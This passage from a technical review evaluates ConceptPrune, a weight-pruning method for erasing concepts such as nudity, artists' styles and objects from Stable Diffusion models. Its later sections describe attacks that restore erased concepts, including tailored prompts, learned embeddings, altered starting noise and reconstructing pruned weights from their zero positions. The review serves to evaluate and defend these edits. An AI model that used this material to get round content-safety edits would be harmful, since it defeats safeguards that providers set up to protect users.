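| English springer | 80.1 | 93.7 |
| French horn | 88.2 | 74.5 |
| Tench | 85.0 | 90.1 |
| Average | 83.5 | 82.8 |

The averages are close, but individual classes differ by up to 14 points, in both directions. The springer has the lowest preserved accuracy of all ten classes in the main results and the highest of the four in the ablation. The French horn's ablation figure may be a copying error, as noted earlier, but that wouldn't explain the springer's results. The averages are therefore more useful than any claim about which object is safest to erase.

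### Painters' styles

To test whether pruning erased artistic styles, Chavhan and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 prompts for each of five painters. After pruning, the average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt was 26.9, the lowest of the nine methods they compared. On the stricter score, the pruned model's picture matched the prompt less well than the original model's in 94% of cases.

ConceptPrune's lead in similarity is small. Selective Amnesia, which trains the whole denoiser, scored 27.1 and did less damage to other pictures. ConceptPrune had the lowest similarity for only two painters, Picasso and Dalí. For Van Gogh, the paper's main example, four of the eight other methods scored lower. The stronger argument for ConceptPrune is that it erases concepts about as well without any training.

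Chavhan and colleagues also report an implausible baseline. They give the unedited model an average similarity of 42.1, the same figure that looked wrong in Deng and colleagues' results, and a strict score of 23%, though comparing that model with itself should give zero. Zhang and colleagues report a similarity of about 31 and a strict score of zero for the unedited model. In their rerun, pruning lowered the similarity from 31 to 25, less than half the 15-point drop that the original figures imply. The strict score after pruning was also lower than originally reported, at 82%, with Picasso at 66% and Dalí at 70%.

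It is hard to judge style from a difference of a few points in CLIP similarity. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* also uses CSD, a measure designed to compare styles. The team compressed Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 80% of its original computation and retrained it. They then used each erasure method to remove the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, and set the compressed model's own CSD score to 100.

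| Method | CSD, style similarity | CLIP similarity to the painters' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, no erasure | 100 | 34.3 |
| ESD | 61 | 30.8 |
| UCE | 65 | 30.5 |
| ConceptPrune | 53 | 30.0 |
| The paper's own method | 39 | 26.3 |

ConceptPrune removed more of the style than ESD or UCE on both measures. Some recognisable style probably remained after pruning, because the paper's own method got the score down to 39, compared with 53 for ConceptPrune. The score of 53 doesn't mean that half of the style survived, since pictures with no trace of these painters might still score well above zero.

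The paper also makes a less convincing argument from images. For the prompt "The Weaver by Vincent van Gogh", the original model drew a woman, and so did the models edited by ESD, UCE and ConceptPrune. The prompt doesn't mention a woman, so the team takes her as a leftover of Van Gogh's painting. But an edit that removes only the style should leave the subject alone, so she could equally be a sign that the edits were precise.

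### Overall picture quality

To check for general damage, Chavhan and colleagues generated images from COCO captions after erasing each painter with ConceptPrune. FID rose from 14.5 to 16.9, and similarity to the captions fell from 31.3 to 29.9. UCE did better on both measures, with an FID of 15.7 and no change in caption similarity. Concept Ablation, which fine-tunes the model to draw a more general concept instead, had a worse FID than ConceptPrune (17.5) but matched the captions better (31.3). Chavhan and colleagues nevertheless write that ConceptPrune maintains general image quality better than both methods.

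Two other teams measured the same things on their own models:

| Erased concept and model | FID: before | FID: ConceptPrune | FID: UCE | CLIP: before | CLIP: ConceptPrune | CLIP: UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five painters, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Chavhan and colleagues) | 14.5 | 16.9 | 15.7 | 31.3 | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| Five painters, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 18.4 | 21.6 | – | 31 | 30 | – |
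| Three painters, compressed Stable Diffusion 2.1 (*Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression*) | 22.2 | 27.9 | 26.6 | 29.44 | 28.94 | 29.28 |
| Nudity, compressed Stable Diffusion 2.1 (*Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression*) | 22.2 | 29.6 | 41.6 | 29.44 | 29.45 | 26.60 |

The FID values are comparable only within a row, so the useful measure is the rise from the first column. The tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, for example, used 5,000 captions instead of 30,000, and smaller samples tend to give higher values. For painters, ConceptPrune raised FID by two to six points, slightly more than UCE did where both were tested.

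For nudity, ConceptPrune did much less damage than UCE. It raised FID by about seven points and left the caption match unchanged, while UCE raised FID by about 19 points and lowered the caption match. This comparison provides COCO results for the nudity edit, which the original paper lacks. It comes from a single experiment on an unusual model, but the team that ran it had a competing method to promote and so no obvious reason to favour ConceptPrune over UCE.

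The damage also depends on which painter is erased. In Zhang and colleagues' rerun, erasing Monet raised FID by seven points, while erasing any of the other four painters raised it by two or three. Erasing Picasso lowered the match with COCO captions from 31 to 26, while the other edits barely changed it. The Picasso figure could be a misprint, because FID for that model rose by less than three points. If the figure is right, erasing Picasso hurt ordinary pictures more than Deng and colleagues' deletion of ten objects at once.

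### Other dogs after the English springer

Testing with COCO captions can miss damage to neighbouring concepts, such as the related dog breeds that disappeared along with the English springer. Chavhan and colleagues don't name the breeds or say how often each one failed.

The reference prompts make this kind of damage likely because they name only a scene. Since neither set of prompts contains another dog, a hidden neuron that responds to fur on any dog passes the comparison test as easily as one that responds only to the springer's markings.

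Using "a dog in a garden" as the reference would protect some of the shared neurons, but others would still narrowly pass the test. Combining this closer reference with a margin like the one in Forget-It-All would help. Even then, some loss may be unavoidable, because a cocker spaniel looks so much like a springer that the model may use many of the same weights for both.

The springer is the only dog in ImageNette, so the published accuracy figures can't show how much erasing it damages other breeds. A direct test would be easy because ResNet-50 can distinguish more than 100 dog breeds. One could erase the springer, generate 500 images of each of ten other breeds with the original and pruned models, and compare how accurately ResNet-50 classifies them. Choosing breeds with varying resemblance to the springer would show how far the damage spreads.

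### Other painters after Van Gogh

Chavhan and colleagues give numbers for only one group of neighbouring concepts, painters. Because earlier work on Concept Ablation found that erasing Van Gogh also removed Monet's style, the group erased Van Gogh with three methods and measured CLIP similarity on the prompts for the other four painters. The first column of figures below, taken from their main results, gives the score after ConceptPrune erases the painter named in that row. The scores for the unedited model are from Zhang and colleagues.

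| Painter | That painter erased | Van Gogh erased: ConceptPrune | Van Gogh erased: UCE | Van Gogh erased: Concept Ablation | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 23.6 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 31.6 | 34 |
| Picasso | 25.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 26.7 | 29 |
| Leonardo da Vinci | 26.5 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 28.4 | 29 |
| Dalí | 29.8 | 31.2 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 31 |
| Average | 26.3 | 30.2 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 31 |

On average, ConceptPrune and UCE preserved the other painters about equally well, and both did better than Concept Ablation. But ConceptPrune scored lowest of the three for Monet, whose style is probably the closest to Van Gogh's, and highest for Picasso and Dalí. Compared with the unedited scores, ConceptPrune lowered Monet's score by about three points and the others by almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues' scores for pruned models are one to four points below the original ones, so their baseline may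 also be low, and the true losses may be somewhat larger.

Erasing Van Gogh with ConceptPrune did not remove Monet's style. Monet prompts had a CLIP similarity of 30.9 after that edit, far above the 23.6 they had after ConceptPrune erased Monet. For Dalí, the same gap is only 1.4 points, so CLIP similarity hardly distinguishes a preserved Dalí style from an erased one. Either pruning removed little of Dalí's style, or CLIP similarity depends mainly on the picture's subject, which a painting's title can convey without the painter's name.

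The second possibility is a problem for the whole test. A photograph of a pond can match the prompt "Water Lilies by Claude Monet" fairly well. Chavhan and colleagues describe the pictures that replace a painter's work as "realistic-looking", as we would expect if the edit also removed weights for painting in general. If other painters' pictures also became more photographic, their CLIP scores might drop only slightly.

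A style measure such as CSD would settle whether erasing one style damages others, but *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* reports it only for the erased painters. For other styles, the paper relies on example pictures, in which ESD, UCE and ConceptPrune all visibly changed styles they should have left alone. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their own method's advantages, so the pictures don't show how common the problem is.

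### Larger and newer models

Chavhan and colleagues also erased the five painters from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL. On version 2.0, the average CLIP similarity on the painters' prompts was 26.5 with their method and 28.5 with UCE. On SDXL, the averages were 27.5 and 28.9. UCE had the lower score only for Dalí on SDXL. The paper gives no scores for either unedited model and no measure of damage to other pictures, so these results can't show whether the edit removed only the painters' styles or degraded the models' images in general.

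Xiahou and colleagues measured erasure and damage on SDXL and its faster version, SDXL-Turbo. They erased nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes, and used trained classifiers to decide whether each picture still contained the concept. Their FID compares the edited model's pictures with the original model's on prompts without the concept, so an edit with no side effects would score close to zero. The table averages the results over the four concepts.

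| Model and denoising steps | Concept gone, %: ConceptPrune | Concept gone, %: UCE | FID: ConceptPrune | FID: UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 50 steps | 51.3 | 66.2 | 81.1 | 65.1 |
| SDXL, 30 steps | 77.9 | 45.0 | 197.3 | 96.7 |
| SDXL-Turbo, 4 steps | 45.0 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| SDXL-Turbo, 1 step | 38.8 | 41.5 | 27.3 | 21.2 |

On SDXL, ConceptPrune removed the concepts more often than UCE but had about twice the FID. For nudity, its success rate was 100% and its FID was 259. An FID that high suggests that the edit badly distorted pictures unrelated to nudity, and a detector won't find nudity in a ruined picture. The small number of pictures (one per prompt) inflates FID, but it can't be the main cause of the high value, because Xiahou and colleagues' own method averaged 43 on the same test.

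ESD is a clear example of the same effect on SDXL-Turbo. It removed the parachute from 83% of the four-step pictures, far more than any other method, but Xiahou and colleagues found that the pictures were dense, abstract and cartoon-like.

These results don't prove that ConceptPrune fails on SDXL. Xiahou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their erasure rate for the parachute on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was lower than in other tests. They also found the church gone from only 28% of pictures, while the classifier in Zhang and colleagues' rerun failed to recognise it in 92%. Unsuitable pruning settings may partly explain these differences, and Xiahou and colleagues don't report the sparsity level or step cut-off they chose for SDXL.

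The cut-off is a particular problem for SDXL-Turbo because the usual value is ten steps, but the model takes at most four, and each contributes much more to the image. Xiahou and colleagues calibrated ConceptPrune with four-step generation and used the same pruned model for the one-step tests. The edit changed about 0.25% of the U-Net's weights, roughly twice the share that Chavhan and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.5, probably because SDXL keeps more of its weights in transformer blocks.

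On SDXL-Turbo, pruning was most successful at removing nudity. Xiahou and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested it on 931 sexual prompts from I2P. They detected nudity in 13.3% of the unedited model's pictures and 0.75% of the pruned model's, a cut of 94%, which almost exactly matches the original result on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Nudity remained in 9.5% of pictures with UCE and 12.9% with ESD.

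However, the same pruned model still produced nudity in 29% of four-step pictures on a different set of prompts written to test its removal. The unedited model did so in 88%, so pruning cut the rate by about two-thirds. Many I2P prompts don't lead to nudity even without an edit, which makes a low count easier to reach. A test of whether a model still draws nudity on request should therefore include direct prompts as well as I2P.

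The Van Gogh results on SDXL-Turbo show again why the pruned model should be compared with the unedited one. With one denoising step, the classifier found no Van Gogh style in 76% of the pruned model's pictures and 58% of the unedited model's, so pruning accounts for only 18 points. With four steps, the figures were 66% and 8%, so pruning accounts for 58 points, even though the pruned model's figure was lower than with one step.

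All the models in these tests use a U-Net. Some newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, instead use a diffusion transformer, a denoiser built from transformer blocks without the U-Net's convolutional blocks. Chavhan and colleagues didn't test one, and neither did Zhang and colleagues or Xiahou and colleagues.

Diffusion transformers also have feed-forward layers, so the same procedure could be applied to them with a search for new settings. Feed-forward layers make up a larger share of these models, so deleting 2% of the weights in each row would remove more of the network. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the text tokens also pass through many of the denoiser's blocks alongside the image and have their own feed-forward layers. Pruning those layers might help erase a concept that the prompt names, or it might work as poorly as pruning the text encoder did in Stable Diffusion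 1.5.

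## Testing the pruned model against attempts to bring the concept back

The tests so far used prompts from a cooperative user. Someone who wants the erased concept back can search for unusual inputs that produce it or, with a copy of the weights, change the model itself. Chavhan and colleagues report that pruned models resist attacks better than most other edited models. Later results depend heavily on what the attacker can see and change.

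### Why deleted weights might resist attacks

The argument for pruning starts from the failure of fine-tuned models against adversarial prompts, which are crafted to make a model produce a concept it was edited to remove. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) studied why this happens in models fine-tuned to erase nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches.

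For each channel (one feature mapped over the whole image grid), they compared its activity in the original model and in the fine-tuned model on prompts that name the concept. They called the five channels in each layer whose activity had dropped most "concept neurons". They then replaced the ordinary prompt $c$ with an adversarial prompt $c_{\text{adv}}$ and measured how much the activity $\tilde z$ of each channel in the fine-tuned model changed:

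$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\tilde z(c) - \tilde z(c_{\text{adv}})\|_1\right]$$

The concept neurons changed more than the other channels. In the published examples, they were active in the original model and quiet after fine-tuning with ESD. Under the adversarial prompt, they became active again and the concept reappeared in the picture. Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can hide a concept without removing it. The parts of the network that draw the concept still work, and the model has only learned not to activate them for the prompts used in training.

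Pruning should help because a deleted weight contributes nothing to the picture, however active a prompt makes the hidden neuron that feeds it.

This evidence is limited because any successful attack puts the concept back into the picture, so we would expect channels that respond to the concept to become active however the attack worked. The measure also adds up raw changes, so a channel with large activations can count both as a concept neuron and as a sensitive one. Dividing each change by the channel's usual activity would have made the comparison fairer. The experiment does show that the fine-tuned model still has working parts for the concept, but not that deleting them would stop every attack.

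Yang and colleagues used gradient descent to learn which individual weights to delete, with the loss from ESD or another fine-tuning method as the objective. They chose not to delete whole concept neurons because a neuron may also serve other concepts, such as a colour or a material. They report that this improved erasure under attack by nearly 40% for nudity and 30% for artistic style. The comparison is useful because pruning and fine-tuning share the same objective, but it isn't perfectly controlled, since pruning can reach every convolutional and linear layer, while ESD changes only cross-attention when erasing styles.

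ConceptPrune chooses which weights to prune without such an objective, so these results don't directly apply to it. It also removes individual connections, so an input that strongly activates a hidden neuron can still affect the image through that neuron's remaining connections.

### What each attacker can see and change

| Attack | What the attacker sees of the edited model | What the attacker changes |
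|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion (MMA) and Ring-A-Bell prompts | nothing | the prompt |
| UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D | the weights | the words of the prompt |
| Concept Inversion | the weights | the text embedding, which normally comes from the text encoder |
| RECALL | the weights | an image given to the model along with the prompt |
| IVO | the weights | the starting noise |
| Recovery from pruned positions | the weights | the weights |

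Users of a web service that accepts only text cannot change the embedding or the starting noise, but someone who has downloaded the model can change everything in the last column.

### Fixed lists of prompts

In the easiest test to pass, the attacker has never seen the pruned model and uses adversarial prompts that other researchers have published. Chavhan and colleagues tested ConceptPrune on two lists of such prompts for nudity. MMA has 1,000 prompts written to get past the text and image filters of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ring-A-Bell is more relevant here because its developers aimed it at erasure methods, including ESD and UCE. Compared with the unedited model, ConceptPrune cut the number of nude pictures by 95.6% on MMA and 85.2% on Ring-A-Bell.

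The table gives Chavhan and colleagues' results for nudity. Higher is better for the two fixed lists, while lower is better for UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Method | Nudity removed on MMA, % | Nudity removed on Ring-A-Bell, % | UnlearnDiffAtk success rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | 95.6 | 85.2 | 64.8 |
| UCE | 63.3 | 67.6 | 93.2 |
| MACE | 57.9 | 56.4 | 89.3 |
| ESD | 87.3 | 52.8 | 76.1 |
| Scissorhands | 94.3 | 86.1 | 22.3 |
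| AdvUnlearn | 93.7 | 85.8 | 21.1 |
| Selective Amnesia | 94.3 | 84.3 | 11.3 |

On the fixed lists, ConceptPrune does much better than UCE and about as well as three methods that rely on training (Scissorhands, AdvUnlearn and Selective Amnesia). These four methods score within two points of one another on both lists. But when the attacker can tailor prompts to the edited model, the attack success rate ranges from 11% to 65% across the four. A good score on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will withstand such an attacker.

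### Prompts tailored to the pruned model

UnlearnDiffAtk uses the edited model's weights to search for words that bring the concept back. Against the model pruned for nudity, it succeeded in 64.8% of attempts, which is too often to call the model secure. Chavhan and colleagues point out that the attack succeeded more often against two models designed for safety, Stable Diffusion 2.0 (73.8%) and Safe Latent Diffusion (82.4%). ConceptPrune also had the lowest attack success rate of the six lightweight methods they tested.

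They class AdvUnlearn, Selective Amnesia and Scissorhands as indirect competitors because these methods need extensive training. That is reasonable when comparing computing time. Li and colleagues found that ConceptPrune took 23 minutes to erase the parachute, while AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against attacks as it erases the concept, took 53 hours. But a developer who edits a model once and then releases it to many people may well accept two days of computing if attacks then succeed much less often.

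Chavhan and colleagues also attacked models with Van Gogh's style or one of four objects erased. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Van Gogh ranked first | Van Gogh in top three | Parachute | Church | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | 2.4 | 24.4 | 34.0 | 21.7 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.0 | 24.6 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Scissorhands | – | – | 24.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
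| ESD | 32.0 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
| UCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 | 22.0 | 38.0 |

The ConceptPrune paper reports that, for styles and objects, the method holds the attack's success rate to "close to 0%". The paper's own table shows this for the garbage truck and, on the strict measure, for Van Gogh, but not for the parachute, which came back in a third of attempts, or the church, which came back in more than a fifth. The average over the four objects is 18%, compared with 43% for UCE and 8% for AdvUnlearn. ConceptPrune did better than UCE on every concept.

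ConceptPrune's rates may also come from fewer prompts than the other methods' rates. Most of the other figures are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 prompts, but ConceptPrune's two Van Gogh figures fit 1 and 10 successes out of 41. Perhaps Chavhan and colleagues left out prompts that produced a Van Gogh without any attack, in which case the attacker's total success would be higher than the table shows. Even with 50 prompts, zero successes, as for the garbage truck, would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

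When several objects were erased at once, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 6% of attempts against ConceptPrune and 22% against UCE. The rate for ConceptPrune is lower than for most of the single-object models, perhaps because combining the masks deletes more weights. But it is also lower than the 7% of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased objects without any attack. An attacker can always use the ordinary prompt, so an attack should succeed at least that often. The two figures therefore probably come from different prompts or different rules for counting success.

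Li and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk against copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that they had pruned themselves, using 80 prompts for each of six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh, and the same four objects. The attack succeeded 61.3% of the time on average. The original figures for these concepts average only 27%, even with the looser measure for Van Gogh.

Different scoring explains part of this gap. Li and colleagues counted Van Gogh as present if he was anywhere in the classifier's top ten, and their nudity detector also counted exposed feet, bellies and armpits. For objects, however, both teams used a ResNet-50 classifier, and Li and colleagues required the object to be its top prediction. Suppose the attack had succeeded every time for nudity and Van Gogh. For the overall average to reach 61.3%, the four objects would still have to average

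$$\frac{6 \times 61.3 - 2 \times 100}{4} \approx 42\%$$

So in this rerun, the attack brought back the objects at least 42% of the time on average, compared with 18% in the original paper. Li and colleagues also kept only prompts for which the unedited model drew the concept in all five trial pictures, and such prompts may be easier to attack. Still, the rerun does not support a rate close to zero. ConceptPrune also did slightly worse than ESD (58.1%) in the rerun, the reverse of their order in the original paper.

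### Learned text embeddings

An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can prompt it with a learned text embedding instead of real words. Concept Inversion learns an embedding that stands for the erased concept, without changing the edited weights. Chavhan and colleagues generated 500 pictures of each object this way and measured how often ResNet-50 recognised the object. The last column repeats their results for ordinary prompts.

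| Erased object | ConceptPrune, learned embedding, % | UCE, learned embedding, % | ESD, learned embedding, % | ConceptPrune, ordinary prompts, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 0.0 | 20.6 | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| Church | 11.0 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 6.0 |
| Parachute | 0.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 7.0 |
| Garbage truck | 6.8 | 89.6 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 3.3 |

This is the best result for pruning in these tests. The learned embeddings brought back most of the objects that UCE and ESD had removed, but with ConceptPrune they worked little better than ordinary prompts. The result fits Yang and colleagues' argument that an attacker can easily reactivate parts of a model that are left intact, but can't use any text to reactivate parts that have been deleted.

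However, the parachute result suggests that Concept Inversion's search wasn't very thorough. The learned embedding never produced a recognisable parachute, although ordinary prompts did in 7% of pictures and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 34% of attempts. Every text prompt becomes an embedding before it reaches the denoiser, so embeddings that bring back a parachute must exist. The average of 4.5% shows that this search failed where it had succeeded against other methods, but a better search could give a higher figure.

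### Prompts transferred from another model

Xiahou and colleagues ranked ConceptPrune as the most robust of five methods on SDXL-Turbo, ahead of their own. On the MMA list, the unedited model produced nudity for 42% of prompts and the pruned model for 6.3%. UCE and ESD reduced the rate only to 36.7% and 38.2%. Prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk also succeeded least often against ConceptPrune, at an average of 8.3% over four concepts, compared with 12.9% for the team's method and 17.9% for UCE.

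Xiahou and colleagues explain in an appendix that they reused UnlearnDiffAtk prompts generated on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to test SDXL-Turbo and didn't run a new search against each edited model. UnlearnDiffAtk normally relies on access to the weights, but in this comparison it was another fixed list of prompts.

The next table compares these transferred prompts with the ordinary prompts from the same paper. Each figure is the percentage of pictures generated with four denoising steps that contained the concept.

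| Concept | Unedited model, transferred prompts | ConceptPrune, transferred prompts | ConceptPrune, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 36.6 | 1.4 | 28.8 |
| Van Gogh | 14.1 | 3.5 | 33.9 |
| Church | 44.3 | 15.9 | 78.4 |
| Parachute | 29.2 | 12.5 | 78.8 |

For all four concepts, the ordinary prompts brought back the concept more often than the adversarial ones. When asked for a church in ordinary words, the pruned model usually produced one, while the adversarial prompts produced one in only 16% of pictures. The prompt sets differ, and the classifiers may too, but gaps this large suggest that the transferred prompts are a weak attack. They didn't work well on the unedited SDXL-Turbo either, and Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts transfer poorly between models.

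Their ranking is useful for a provider worried about users who copy prompts from the internet, but it can't show how well ConceptPrune on SDXL-Turbo would withstand a prompt search tailored to the pruned model. The pruned model's images were also noticeably degraded, which by itself makes any concept harder to detect.

### Starting noise and image prompts

The attacks so far all work through the text, but Li and colleagues also tested two that use other inputs. RECALL gives the model an adversarial image along with the prompt. IVO, the team's own attack, keeps the prompt unchanged and alters the starting noise. ConceptPrune was the only pruning method among the nine methods they attacked. The table shows five of them, including STEREO, another fine-tuning method built to resist attacks. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over the six concepts.

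| Attack | ConceptPrune | UCE | ESD | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 18.1 | 23.3 | 18.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| P4D | 6.5 | 17.1 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 61.3 | 89.5 | 58.1 | 25.7 | 24.8 |
| RECALL (image) | 73.5 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 62.1 | 50.2 |
| IVO (starting noise) | 69.0 | 86.5 | 94.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Average of the five | 45.7 | 61.4 | 52.7 | 30.1 | 28.1 |

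ConceptPrune ranks sixth of the nine methods on average. The average understates the risk, though, because a real attacker would choose whichever attack works best. Li and colleagues recommend judging each method by its worst result. ConceptPrune's worst result is 73.5%, which still ranks sixth. Their own method, CeFlune, is the best of the nine at 45%.

The low P4D figures don't show that the pruned models strongly resist attack. In the same paper, these models produced the erased concept for about 12% of ordinary prompts, roughly twice P4D's success rate. P4D seems mostly to have produced pictures of something else, since its pictures matched their prompts poorly, with a CLIP similarity of only 11, while attacks through the starting noise reached 30.

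Pruning offers less protection against attempts to bring the concept back than the argument about concept neurons might suggest. ConceptPrune chooses which weights to delete by running a few dozen calibration prompts from ordinary random noise. Unusual starting noise could lead the model to draw a parachute without the deleted weights, using others that never ranked highly in those runs.

The IVO result depends partly on how many tries the attacker gets. For each prompt, Li and colleagues generated 30 pictures and counted a success if the detector found the concept in at least one. They didn't report the success rate with 30 ordinary random starts, but we can roughly estimate it from their results for ordinary prompts. If one picture contains the concept with probability $q$, and tries are independent, at least one of 30 contains it with probability $1-(1-q)^{30}$.

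| Erased concept | Concept present in one ordinary picture, % | Present in at least one of 30, if independent, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 14.5 | 99 |
| Van Gogh | 25.5 | 100 |
| Church | 24.0 | 100 |
| Parachute | 6.5 | 87 |
| Garbage truck | 0.5 | 14 |
| Tench | 0.0 | 0 |
| Average | 11.8 | 67 |

The estimated average of 67% is very close to IVO's 69%. The estimate is probably too high, because tries with the same prompt aren't independent. Some prompts will nearly always defeat the edit and others nearly never will. Even so, repeated sampling could account for much of IVO's success against ConceptPrune, and only a control with 30 ordinary starts would show how much the altered noise adds. If repeated sampling does explain much of the success, IVO would be less impressive as an attack, but anyone relying on ConceptPrune would still have reason to worry, because retrying a prompt with new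 random seeds takes no special knowledge.

IVO's attacker also begins with reference pictures that show the concept. When a church appears in the result, the model may have generated part of it from information about churches that remains in its weights and reconstructed the rest from information in the starting noise. The success rate doesn't separate these two sources. The distinction matters for the claim that the pruned weights still store the concept, though it hardly matters to a company trying to keep explicit pictures off its service.

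Li and colleagues ran these attacks only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also adapted ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3, but the edit damaged that model's ordinary pictures so badly (CLIP similarity fell from 25.4 to 15.2) that attacking it would reveal little.

### Recovering a concept from the zeros

Chavhan and colleagues argue that a developer could release a pruned model without worrying that users will remove the safeguard, since there is no separate filter to switch off. But Zhang and colleagues found that pruning reveals which weights mattered most for the erased concept. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so anyone who opens the file can find the pruned weights by looking for zeros. Fine-tuning doesn't reveal them this way, because it adjusts weights without setting them to zero.

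Zhang and colleagues tested whether these positions are enough to bring a concept back. Their attacker has the pruned model but not the original values of the deleted weights, and uses no training images or retraining. The attacker estimates the deleted values from their positions and the surviving weights. The estimates had the correct sign for more than 70% of the deleted weights, compared with 50% for random guessing.

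The attack repaired the model in about seven minutes and raised classifier accuracy on erased objects from 8% to 54% on average. It also partly restored painters' styles and nudity. The team reports that the repaired models kept their general picture quality.

How much this matters depends on which other models are available. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 is public, so nobody needs to repair a pruned copy to generate parachutes. The attack is a real threat when a developer trains a new model and releases only the pruned version. Permanent erasure would also be most valuable then, because users have no unedited copy to turn to.

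Yang and colleagues list easy recovery as an advantage of their own pruning method, since an owner who keeps the original weights only has to store a small zero-one mask to switch the erasure on or off. But if the pruned model is released to the public, anyone can see from the zeros which weights were pruned.

The attack should also apply to other pruning methods. Forget-It-All also sets single weights in $W_2$ to zero, and it selects them more precisely than ConceptPrune does, so its zeros may show even more accurately which weights matter for the concept. Zhang and colleagues claim that their attack works however the developer has altered those weights, as long as the attacker knows which ones they are. If so, a developer has to hide their positions, and replacing the zeros with another recognisable value won't help.

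Someone with the weights can also train the model further. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which an erased concept reappeared after fine-tuning on data unrelated to it. Nothing in a pruned model keeps the deleted weights at zero during such training. Xiahou and colleagues don't test against this kind of attacker because, they argue, a developer isn't responsible for what others do to released weights. That may be fair, but it leaves open how long an erasure lasts after release.

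### Hiding the zeros with noise

Zhang and colleagues propose a simple defence that needs no retraining. They replace each zeroed weight with a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_M$. If the ordinary weights in the layer also roughly follow a normal distribution around zero, with standard deviation $\sigma_U$, a pruned weight can look like an ordinary small weight.

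If the noise level $\sigma_M$ is too low, the pruned weights form a visible cluster around zero, but if it is too high, the noise weakens the erasure and eventually degrades the images.

Suppose an attacker looks at all the weights between $-w$ and $w$. If a share $\alpha$ of the weights was pruned, the probability that a weight in this window is one of them is

$$p(w) = \frac{\alpha\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_M}\right)}{\alpha\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_M}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_U}\right)}$$

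The function erf gives the share of a normal distribution that lies within $w$ of zero. The numerator is therefore the share of all weights that are both pruned and inside the window, and the denominator adds the ordinary weights inside it.

Suppose ConceptPrune removed 2% of the weights in one of the smallest $W_2$ matrices, or 8,192 of 409,600. If the ordinary weights have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the attacker uses a window of $w = 0.0001$, about 0.27% of the ordinary weights fall inside the window.

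| Noise $\sigma_M$ | Share of pruned weights in the window | Pruned weights in the window | Ordinary weights in the window | $p(w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 68% | 5,593 | 1,068 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 65 | 1,068 | 6% |

With the smaller noise, the attacker finds about two-thirds of the pruned positions and is right 84% of the time, so the defence hides very little. With the larger noise, the attacker finds only 65 of the 8,192 positions and is right 6% of the time. Picking weights at random would be right 2% of the time, so the attacker still does better than chance. This advantage disappears only when $\sigma_M$ equals $\sigma_U$, which makes $p(w)$ equal to $\alpha$ for every window.

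An attacker can also choose a wider window. With the smaller noise, a window of $w = 0.0003$ contains 99.7% of the pruned weights, and 72% of the weights in it are pruned. With the larger noise, the attacker needs $w = 0.01$ to capture 68% of the pruned weights. That window contains 27% of the whole matrix, and only about 5% of the weights in it are pruned.

The larger noise hides the positions of the deleted weights well, but its standard deviation is a third of that of the ordinary weights. ConceptPrune tends to delete weights fed by very active hidden neurons, so noise in those positions affects the output more than it would elsewhere. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the deleted weights their exact original sizes but random signs, and this restored the concept much less well than correct signs with random sizes. The filler noise also has random signs, so I expect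 that too much of it is more likely to degrade the pictures than to restore the concept.

The formula applies only to an attacker who judges each weight by its size, not to one who looks for patterns across a row or column, where ConceptPrune's deletions may be far from random. It also assumes that each layer's weights are approximately normally distributed. The pruned weights will be harder to spot than the formula predicts if a layer has more near-zero weights than a normal distribution would, and easier if it has fewer. A developer could check this before release by counting the near-zero weights in each matrix of the original model.

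## What pruning guarantees compared with projection edits

A mathematical guarantee for an erasure method could cover prompts and attacks that nobody tested. The formulas behind projection edits determine in advance what happens to certain text vectors. Chavhan and colleagues state no such guarantee for ConceptPrune, but a weaker one follows from its scores.

### The formula behind UCE

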